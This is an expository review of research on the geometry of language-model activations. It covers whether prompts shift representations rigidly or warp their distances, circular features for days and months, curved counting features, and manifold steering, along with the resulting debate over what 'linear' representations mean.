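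Models with higher scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, tended to have displacements that agreed more with those in Qwen2.5-32B, the most capable model in the study ($r = 0.78$). The correlation between agreement and model size was weaker and not statistically significant ($r = 0.31$). The researchers note that capability and the quality of the training data may be confounded. Five of the other models also belong to the Qwen2.5 family, which could raise their agreement with Qwen2.5-32B.

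### Questions that shift together

The nearest thing to a rigid shift comes from an experiment in which the task stays the same and only the subject matter changes. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, gave models short lists of facts, such as "Petra eats the buckwheat" and "Freya eats the amaranth", and then asked what one of the people eats. Zhou recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt and proposed that it has the form

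$$h(C,q) = c_C + a_p + \varepsilon,$$

where $c_C$ depends only on the list $C$, $a_p$ depends only on whether question $q$ is about the first, second or a later fact, and $\varepsilon$ is a small error. Without the error, replacing all the names and foods would move the activations for every question by the same vector. That is a translation, so the distances between the questions would stay exactly the same.

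In lists of two facts, Zhou measured how the activation changed when the question switched from the first fact to the second. For 64 new pairs of names, the average cosine between this change and the average change from other lists was 0.93 in Qwen2.5-7B, 0.88 in Gemma-3-4B and 0.92 in Llama-3.1-8B. When Zhou reversed the order of the facts but asked about the same people, the direction of the change reversed, with cosines of −0.93, −0.82 and −0.85. The activation therefore depended much more on a fact's place in the list than on the person's name.

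In lists of four facts, the shared vectors $a_p$ explained 66% of the variance between questions in Qwen, 29% in Gemma and 49% in Llama. The shift is roughly rigid in Qwen and much less so in Gemma, where most of the variation is specific to each list. The cosines also ignore length, so they can't show that the distances stayed the same. Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to a change of position only, but it is still an approximation.

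The models do use the shared part. Zhou took the average change between two places in the list and added it to the activation for a question about a new list. Qwen then answered with the intended fact in 84% of cases, Gemma in 54% and Llama in 36%. Adding random directions of the same length produced the intended fact in at most 0.01% of cases.

The shared arrangement exists only in some layers. In Gemma, adding the vector worked in 44% of cases after block 22 and in none after block 23, and the variance explained by the $a_p$ fell from 29% to 5%. By then the activation had begun to contain the answer, which differs from list to list. A change of context can therefore be close to a translation at one layer and not at the next. Zhang and colleagues took their main measurements just before the output, after the layers where Zhou's shared arrangement exists.

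### A translation that changes later distances

An exact translation in an early layer can change distances in later layers. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, used prompts with three facts, each stating whether a small graph has a connection between two points. One instruction asked whether the connection in fact 1 is present, and another asked about fact 2. The researchers computed the average difference between the activations for the two instructions and added it at an early layer of Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, while the written prompt still asked about fact 1.

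The edit added the same vectors whatever the facts were, so at that layer it preserved every distance between prompts with different facts. It still changed the task, and each model switched to the other instruction's answer on all 512 prompts where the two answers differed, counting edits in both directions.

Mohapatra and Bassett also measured how far apart the outputs of later attention heads were with and without a given fact. For each head, they divided each fact's mean squared distance by the total for all three facts. In one Gemma head, the edit raised fact 2's share by 97.1 percentage points, so the share must have gone from less than 3% to more than 97%. In the corresponding Qwen head, it rose by 91.8 points. A similarity map would have left these shares unchanged, so the edit changed the distances relative to each other.

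These are the outputs of single heads, which form only part of the residual stream, but the effect was widespread. On a score where 1 means a complete switch from fact 1 to fact 2, the median over all heads in the late layers was 0.93 in Gemma and 0.85 in Qwen. As in the number experiments, part of the change may reflect the answer, because heads that help produce it have to respond to whichever fact the question is about.

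Another test depends less on the answer. The researchers gave fine-tuned versions of the two models a task in which the answer is "true" only if two connections are both present. The first connection was always absent, so the correct answer was "false" whether or not the second was present. They then pushed an earlier head in the direction that the first connection would have pushed it. The first connection matters only when the second is present. In that case, the mean squared response in a later head was 1.40 times as large in Gemma and 1.53 times as large in Qwen as when the second was absent, which means the same push moved the later head about 18% and 24% farther.

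Mohapatra and Bassett also estimated a matrix for each prompt that predicts how a later head responds to a change in an earlier one, once with the task edit and once without it. If later layers were linear, shifting the activations would leave this matrix unchanged. Compared with the average of the two matrices, the matrix for the model's current task reduced the squared prediction error by 53.6% in Gemma but by only 5.0% in Qwen. This is evidence that the task changes how differences spread through the network, though the evidence is much weaker for Qwen.

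### Rearranged days and dates

David and Fomin's correlations for the scrambled weekdays used only the order of the distances, but another of their results uses the distances themselves. They calculated the participation ratio, an estimate of how many dimensions a set of points effectively occupies:

$$\text{PR} = \frac{(\sum_k \lambda_k)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2},$$

where $\lambda_k$ is the variance along the $k$th principal component. A similarity map multiplies all the variances by the same factor, so it can't change this ratio. For the seven weekdays in Gemma-31B, the ratio was 4.0 when the prompt arranged the days in a cycle and 1.8 when it arranged them in a branching tree. In Qwen-27B, the values were 3.8 and 2.1. The days and the place of measurement were the same in both conditions, so no combination of rotation, shift and rescaling can account for the difference.

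Changing only the question had a very different effect. David and Fomin arranged 31 everyday nouns in a tree and asked Gemma-31B about them with 36 kinds of question. The kind of question accounted for 97% of the variance in the activations' positions. With this shift removed, the arrangement for each question correlated with the consensus over all the questions at 0.70 on average. So the tree mostly moved as a whole, but not rigidly, since a typical noun was still off its consensus position by three-quarters of the distance between a parent and its child.

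When the prompt only mentioned a weekday or asked for a short story about it, the distances between weekdays in Gemma-31B still fitted the scrambled order better than the normal one. This suggests that the effect doesn't come only from the answer the model is about to give. The correlations with the two orders differed by about 0.5, compared with 0.9 when the prompt asked about the order.

David and Fomin also tested whether the model uses the new arrangement. About halfway through the network, they replaced the activation of the day in the question with that of another day. In every trial, Gemma-31B then named the day after the substitute, following the scrambled order when the prompt imposed one and the normal order when it didn't. However, they made the replacement at the token for the day itself, where the distances can still follow the normal order. The test therefore shows that the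 model applies the stated rule to the substituted day, but not that the changed distances at the end of the prompt affect the answer. David and Fomin acknowledge that they haven't identified the direction responsible.

A study of dates also reports that a question can change the shape of an arrangement. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, wrote prompts in which three people each do something on a different date, and the model has to name one of them. To test for a particular shape, such as a circle, they worked out the distances $d_{ij}$ that the dates would have on it. They then fitted a linear projection $W$ from the activations to three dimensions that reproduced those distances as well as possible. On dates left out of the fit, they measured the remaining error, or stress:

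$$S = \frac{\sum_{i<j}\big(\|Wx_i-Wx_j\|-d_{ij}\big)^2}{\sum_{i<j} d_{ij}^2}.$$

In all five instruction-tuned models tested, which had 2 to 70 billion parameters, a circle fitted best when the question was who acted first, and separate clusters fitted best when the question was which person's date fell in a given season.

This result is weak evidence about isometry because the researchers fitted a new projection for each question. Like SVCCA, the method can only detect a change that a linear map can't undo. It also ranks shapes by how well they fit, so a circle of dates could still be present in other directions when clusters fit best. Tiblias and colleagues suggest that models may hold several valid shapes at once.

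The clusters may also have a simpler explanation, that the model copies the season's name from the question. The researchers measured the activations at the end of questions such as "The only person born in spring is", and labelled each activation with the correct person's date. That date necessarily falls in the named season, so copying the word "spring" could produce perfect clusters without changing how the model represents any date. The accuracy figures make this more plausible, because Qwen2.5-3B had the cleanest season clusters of all the models but named the right person only 26% of the time, compared with 33% for a random choice among three names.

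Tiblias and colleagues found that adding noise to two fitted dimensions at the date in the first layer of Llama-3.2-3B lowered accuracy, while adding noise to two random dimensions had no detectable effect. This supports the idea that the model uses date information in the fitted directions, but it doesn't test the change from a circle to clusters.

### Straighter paths through a text

In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) measured angles along a text instead of distances between concepts. The activations at successive tokens, $x_1, x_2, x_3, \dots$, form a path, and its curvature is the angle between one step, $x_{k+1}-x_k$, and the next. A similarity map preserves these angles. A path of two steps of length 1 ends 2 away from its start if it is straight, but 1.41 away if it turns 90 degrees between the steps.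 A change in the angle therefore usually means a change in relative distances.

In the main experiment, the researchers placed 36 common words on a hidden 6-by-6 grid and gave Gemma-2-27B a random walk over it, up to 1,024 tokens long. With more of the walk in its context, the model got better at predicting which words could come next. In the middle layers, the path through a short test walk also became straighter, by 0.75 standard deviations between a short and a long context. In a second version, each point of a smaller hidden grid stood for four related words, and the researchers left some transitions between words out of the context. The path became straighter for these unseen transitions too (0.6 standard deviations), so the model wasn't just repeating word pairs it had seen.

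The result was different for tasks with worked examples, which are more like the parity prompt because the model has to apply a rule to each input. When the model had to name a country's capital, more examples made the path straighter over the fixed formatting between question and answer, but made no significant difference over the answer itself. For multiple-choice riddles, the path over the answer became more curved.

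The grid experiment is evidence that the directions between successive steps changed, and therefore that the shape changed. But the points on the path are successive positions in one text, with one more token read at each, rather than a fixed set of concepts under two prompts. The lack of straightening in the capital-city answers doesn't support isometry, because many other distances and angles could have changed without affecting the measure of straightening.

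### Stretching by a layer and by a recurrent network

*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) uses a measure that would reveal a local isometry directly. For each of 32 layers, it computes 1,000 exact Jacobians, one for each sampled activation, in models with residual streams of 4,096 dimensions (Llama and OLMo) or 2,560 (Gemma). A layer adds its output $f(h)$ to the stream, so its Jacobian is

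$$J = I + \frac{\partial f}{\partial h}.$$

If the layer added the same vector to every activation, the second term would be zero and all the singular values would be 1. In general, they lie within $m$ of 1, where $m$ is the largest singular value of $\partial f/\partial h$. The residual connection therefore keeps a layer close to an isometry only if the vector the layer adds changes little when its input changes.

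The analysis records the condition number of each Jacobian, which is the largest singular value divided by the smallest and equals 1 for a local similarity map. It also records the Frobenius norm, which is 64 for an isometry in 4,096 dimensions, but a mixture of stretching and shrinking could also give 64. The eigenvalues come from the average of the 1,000 Jacobians, and averaging can hide an isometry. For example, a quarter turn to the left and a quarter turn to the right both preserve every distance, but the average of their matrices is zero. A test of isometry should therefore use the singular values of the individual Jacobians.

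Even these don't measure the effect of a prompt, because the computation sends each activation through a layer by itself and attention can't bring in information from the rest of the prompt. To compare two prompts, one could compute the Jacobian from the number's embedding to its activation in a late layer, once under the neutral prompt ($J_N$) and once under the parity prompt ($J_P$). Under the neutral prompt, a small change $\delta$ in the embedding has squared length $\delta^\top J_N^\top J_N\,\delta$ in the late layer. The two prompts therefore give the same local distances exactly when $J_N^\top J_N = J_P^\top J_P$.

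Matrices of this kind are examples of a Riemannian metric, which assigns a length to every small change at every point of a curved space. *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations* (Pellegrino and Chadwick, 2025) develops a Riemannian framework for recurrent neural networks, which repeatedly update a single state. The framework derives the shape of a network's activations from the shape of its inputs. Pellegrino and Chadwick used it to study how this geometry changes over time, and report that such warping, which changes the distances between activations, is a fundamental feature of how these networks solve tasks.

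A made-up network with a single unit shows how warping can produce a decision. Suppose its state changes at the rate $dx/dt = x - x^3$, which pushes positive states towards 1 and negative states towards −1. A small difference between two starting points near $x_0$ grows or shrinks by the factor

$$\frac{\partial x(t)}{\partial x_0} = \frac{e^{t}}{\big(1+x_0^2(e^{2t}-1)\big)^{3/2}}.$$

After two units of time, this factor is 7.4 at the boundary between the classes ($x_0 = 0$) and 0.14 at $x_0 = 0.5$. States that start at −0.1 and 0.1 end up 1.19 apart, while states that start at 0.5 and 0.7 end up 0.017 apart, although both pairs start 0.2 apart. No affine map, and therefore no similarity map, can do this, because an affine map stretches every part of a line equally.

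Zhang and colleagues expect a parity prompt to have a similar effect on neighbours such as 2 and 3. However, a recurrent network applies the same weights at every step, while a transformer has different weights in each layer. Pellegrino and Chadwick's result is therefore a reason to look for warping in language models, and a metric like theirs is one way to measure it.

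## Whether curved features count against linear directions

In some language models, the days of the week form a loop in activation space, and the number of characters in a line of text follows a winding curve. A feature like this has no single direction, so some researchers have taken it as evidence against the linear representation hypothesis. Curved features also complicate the question of isometry, because the distance between two points on a curve can be measured along the curve or straight across.

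### Two distances on a circle

Suppose the seven days sit at equal steps around a circle of radius 1. The distance along the circle between days $k$ steps apart is $2\pi k/7$, and the straight-line distance is $2\sin(\pi k/7)$. These are 0.90 and 0.87 for neighbours such as Monday and Tuesday, and 2.69 and 1.95 for Monday and Thursday, which are three steps apart. Along the circle, Thursday is therefore three times as far from Monday as Tuesday is, but only 2.25 times as far in a straight line.

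### Circles for days and months

Chris Olah and Josh Batson asked in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* how a network should represent a feature that varies continuously. Two neurons could store the orientation of a curve in an image as a sine and a cosine, but one image model uses about ten neurons, each responding to a range of orientations.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for irreducible multi-dimensional features in language models. They called a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift splits it into parts that vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or into parts that never occur together. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They then grouped similar directions and found circles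 for days, months and twentieth-century years in GPT-2, and for days and months in Mistral 7B.

They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 got only 8 weekday questions right, about what guessing would give, so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it. In Mistral and Llama, the researchers moved the activation to another day's point on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. They also moved the activation to points inside and outside Mistral's circle, and the results suggest that the model gets the day from the angle.

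Points between the days on the circle are also meaningful. Mistral placed "very early on Monday" closer to Sunday and "very late on Monday" closer to Tuesday.

### Counting characters in a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text with a fixed line width. The model has to count the characters since the last break, compare the count with the width, and check whether the next word fits.

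Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. A linear probe still recovered the count after layer 1 with an $R^2$ of 0.985, so an accurate linear probe doesn't show that the model stores the count along a straight line. Removing those six dimensions greatly increased the model's prediction error where a line break came next, but had little effect elsewhere. Replacing the activations' components in those dimensions with the average for another count changed where the model broke the line.

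The curve lets the model detect when a line of text is nearly full, which a straight line would not. Some attention heads apply a linear map that turns the curve for the current count until each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. The inner product of count and width is then large when the text line is nearly full. If the counts and widths lay on a straight line, a linear map could only rescale and shift them, and their product would keep rising, with no peak near the end of the text line.

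Bending also keeps the 150 counts distinct without making some activations much longer than others. But in so few dimensions, the curve has to double back on itself. As the difference between two counts grows, the cosine between their activations falls below zero, then rises above zero again. Straight-line distance therefore doesn't always increase with that difference, although distance along the curve does.

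### A feature's own distances

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, propose that distance along such a curve reflects distance within the feature itself, for example the number of days between two dates. They define a feature as a set of values $z$ with a distance $d(z,z')$ between them, and make two assumptions about the unit vectors $\phi(z)$ that represent the values. One is that values and vectors correspond one to one and continuously. The other is that, for nearby values, the cosine depends only on their distance:

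$$\cos\big(\phi(z),\phi(z')\big) = g\big(d(z,z')^2\big),$$

where $g$ is a smooth function that decreases at zero.

The squared distance between two unit vectors is $2 - 2\cos$, and $g(0) = 1$, so for a short step

$$\|\phi(z)-\phi(z')\|^2 \approx -2g'(0)\,d(z,z')^2.$$

Every short step is therefore stretched by the same factor, $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}$. These steps add up, so the length of any path on the curve is that factor times its length in the feature. The second assumption covers only nearby values, so it does not determine the straight-line distance between distant ones.

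That assumption, which requires the same $g$ everywhere on the curve, already contains much of the conclusion. It failed for the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2. The years were almost exactly in order along the curve, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but recent years were farther apart than early ones. When Modell and colleagues instead measured the distance between years by the difference in $\log(2019 - \text{year})$, where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release, the correlation with distance along the curve rose to 0.99. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901.

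The good fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction, since we can make any curve fit by choosing the feature's distances after measuring the curve. It is still some evidence, because a simple formula fits all hundred years. Calendar dates passed the test with the obvious circular distance (0.97), and colours gave weaker support. The researchers ran those two tests on an OpenAI text-embedding model, after reducing its 3,072 dimensions to a few principal components.

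### Curves from word statistics

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive these shapes from how often words appear together. If $P_{ij}$ is the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur close together and $P_i$ is the frequency of word $i$, the relevant quantity is approximately

$$M_{ij} \approx \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}.$$

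Simple word-embedding models learn the leading eigenvectors of this matrix. The central assumption is translation symmetry, meaning $M_{ij}$ for two months depends only on the time between them, so it is the same for January and March as for June and August. Karkada and colleagues found that real text closely fits this assumption.

The eigenvectors of such a matrix are sines and cosines. If $x$ runs from −1 to 1 over the year, the embedding of a month is proportional to

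$$\big(a_1\cos\pi x,\; a_1\sin\pi x,\; a_2\cos2\pi x,\; a_2\sin2\pi x,\;\dots\big).$$

The first pair of coordinates traces a circle, and the later pairs add ripples that repeat two, three or more times a year. If the association between months decays exponentially with the time between them, as it roughly does, then for many evenly spaced words $a_n = \sqrt{2\sigma/(1+\sigma^2\pi^2n^2)}$, where $\sigma$ sets how slowly the association decays. For $\sigma = 1$, $a_2$ is about half of $a_1$. A sequence with two ends, such as historical years, gives an open curve with similar ripples.

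We can add such a ripple to the circle of weekdays by giving each day a second pair of coordinates that traces a circle of radius 0.5 twice a week.

| Days apart | Along the circle | Straight across | Along the rippled curve | Straight across, with ripple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 1.27 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.56 | 2.54 | 1.84 |
| 3 | 2.69 | 1.95 | 3.81 | 2.00 |

The ripple multiplies every distance along the curve by $\sqrt2$, but it changes straight-line distances unevenly. Neighbouring days move 35% farther apart, while days three apart move only 2% farther apart.

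Translation symmetry also gives a reason for Modell and colleagues' assumption that one function $g$ applies everywhere, since no month is special. The exponential decay fits their theory less well. Their theory requires $1-\cos$ to shrink with the square of the distance, but under exponential decay it shrinks in proportion to the distance. The measured length of a path would then grow without limit as the path is divided into shorter steps. A model with few dimensions avoids this by keeping only the slower waves, which form a smooth curve.

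The proofs concern word embeddings, not transformers, but the shapes they predict also matched the internal activations of large language models. The shapes persisted in embeddings of moderate dimension even when Karkada and colleagues deleted every sentence that mentioned two months together. They attribute this to the many other words whose use varies with the time of year, which still let a model recover the order of the months.

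### Steering along a curve

A steering vector moves an activation in a straight line, so if activations lie along a curve, steering can take them off it. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared the straight route with one that follows the curve in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, using Llama 3.1 8B. Their questions included "What day is four days after Monday?" and similar ones about months, letters and ages. For each possible answer, they averaged the activations at layer 28, and they fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted another curve through the model's average output probabilities. Then they replaced the activation with points along each route from one answer to another and recorded the outputs.

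The table shows how well distances between activations, measured each way, correlated with distances along the output curve. It also shows how far the steered outputs strayed from that curve, where 0 means they stayed on it.

| Task | Correlation, along the curve | Correlation, straight line | Straying, along the curve | Straying, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
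| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The probability passed from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday in order along the curve, but jumped between days that aren't neighbours along the straight line. *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a post by Goodfire, the company behind the work, adds that some of the probability along the straight line went to words that aren't days.

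A flat circle can't fully explain this. On a perfect circle, straight-line distance and distance along the circle correlate at 0.99 for seven days and 0.97 for twelve months, well above the measured 0.89 and 0.53. A straight path across such a circle from Monday to Thursday would also pass through the angles for Tuesday and Wednesday in order. Ripples in other dimensions are a likely reason for both differences. Modell and colleagues found that the weekday and month loops in Mistral, which look flat in two dimensions, also bend through a third.

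Wurgaft and colleagues call the relation between the two curves an approximate isometry, up to scale, but correlations of 0.999 are weaker evidence for this than they seem. If two curves pass through 26 letters in the same order, one in equal steps and the other with every second step twice as long as the rest, the distances between letters on one curve still correlate at 0.999 with those on the other. A correlation this high rules out a large gradual stretch, such as the one Modell and colleagues found for recent years, but not uneven steps between neighbours.

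The steering result also follows partly from how the curve was fitted. The curve from Monday to Thursday runs through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, where we would expect the model to answer "Tuesday" and "Wednesday". The straight and curved routes both end at Thursday, so the comparison matters mainly to someone who wants the points in between.

A further test avoids some of this circularity. Wurgaft and colleagues started from a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it. The paths they found followed the activation curve more closely than a straight line did, with an $R^2$ of 0.47 to 0.78 across the four tasks, compared with 0.23 to 0.42 for the straight line. But layer 28 is near the end of a 32-layer model, where the activations are already closely related to the coming answer, so a similarity between the activation and output curves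 is less surprising there than in earlier layers.

### Two meanings of "linear"

Replying to Engels and colleagues in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah wrote that earlier definitions, including his own team's, had confused the claim that each feature is one-dimensional with the claim that features behave linearly. By linear behaviour he means that features combine by addition and that scaling a feature's vector changes its intensity. A circle can satisfy both conditions. If the days of the week lie on a circle, each day has its own ray from the origin. Moving outwards along Monday's ray gives a stronger "Monday", while turning towards another ray changes the day. A probe or steering vector for a single day still corresponds to a direction.

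Engels and colleagues accept this. They call their features linear because the features lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace, and non-linear only because that subspace has more than one dimension. Their data also fit the scaling condition, since the circles in GPT-2 had an extra "intensity" direction that made the shape more like a cone.

The constant-offset form of the hypothesis still fails for the days of the week, because no fixed vector leads from each day to the next. On the circle, the step from Monday to Tuesday and the step from Thursday to Friday point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.90. The seven steps add up to zero, so averaging them to find a "next day" vector gives zero. However, a single linear map, a rotation by 51 degrees, takes every day to the next and preserves all distances. The attention heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku that line up counts with widths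 use a linear map in a similar way.

Curved features refute the claim that every feature is a single direction, but not the claim that models add features together and read them with linear maps. Olah considers the second claim more important. If that claim were false, he writes, researchers would have to rethink basic questions such as how to interpret a model's weights.

### Isometry along a curve

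Neither meaning of "linear" requires a change of context to preserve distances. If a prompt added the ripple to the circle of weekdays, distances along the curve would stay in proportion, but the ratios of the straight-line distances would change. Cosines, CKA and the Procrustes fit depend on straight-line geometry, so they would detect a deformation. Modell and colleagues and Wurgaft and colleagues report isometries, but they compare activations with a calendar or with the model's outputs, not the same concepts under two prompts, so their results don't show whether prompts distort distances this way. David and Fomin's scrambled weekdays show that a prompt can even change the order of the points.

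Distance along a curve can also hide a change that matters. In the earlier example of the tenfold parity stretch, joining 2, 3, 4 and 5 in order makes a zigzag path. The stretch lengthens every step by the same factor, so the geometry looks intact when measured along the path, even though 2 has a new nearest neighbour in a straight line. Zhang, Lin and Chen's argument from discrete classes concerns straight-line distances, because those limit what a linear readout can separate.
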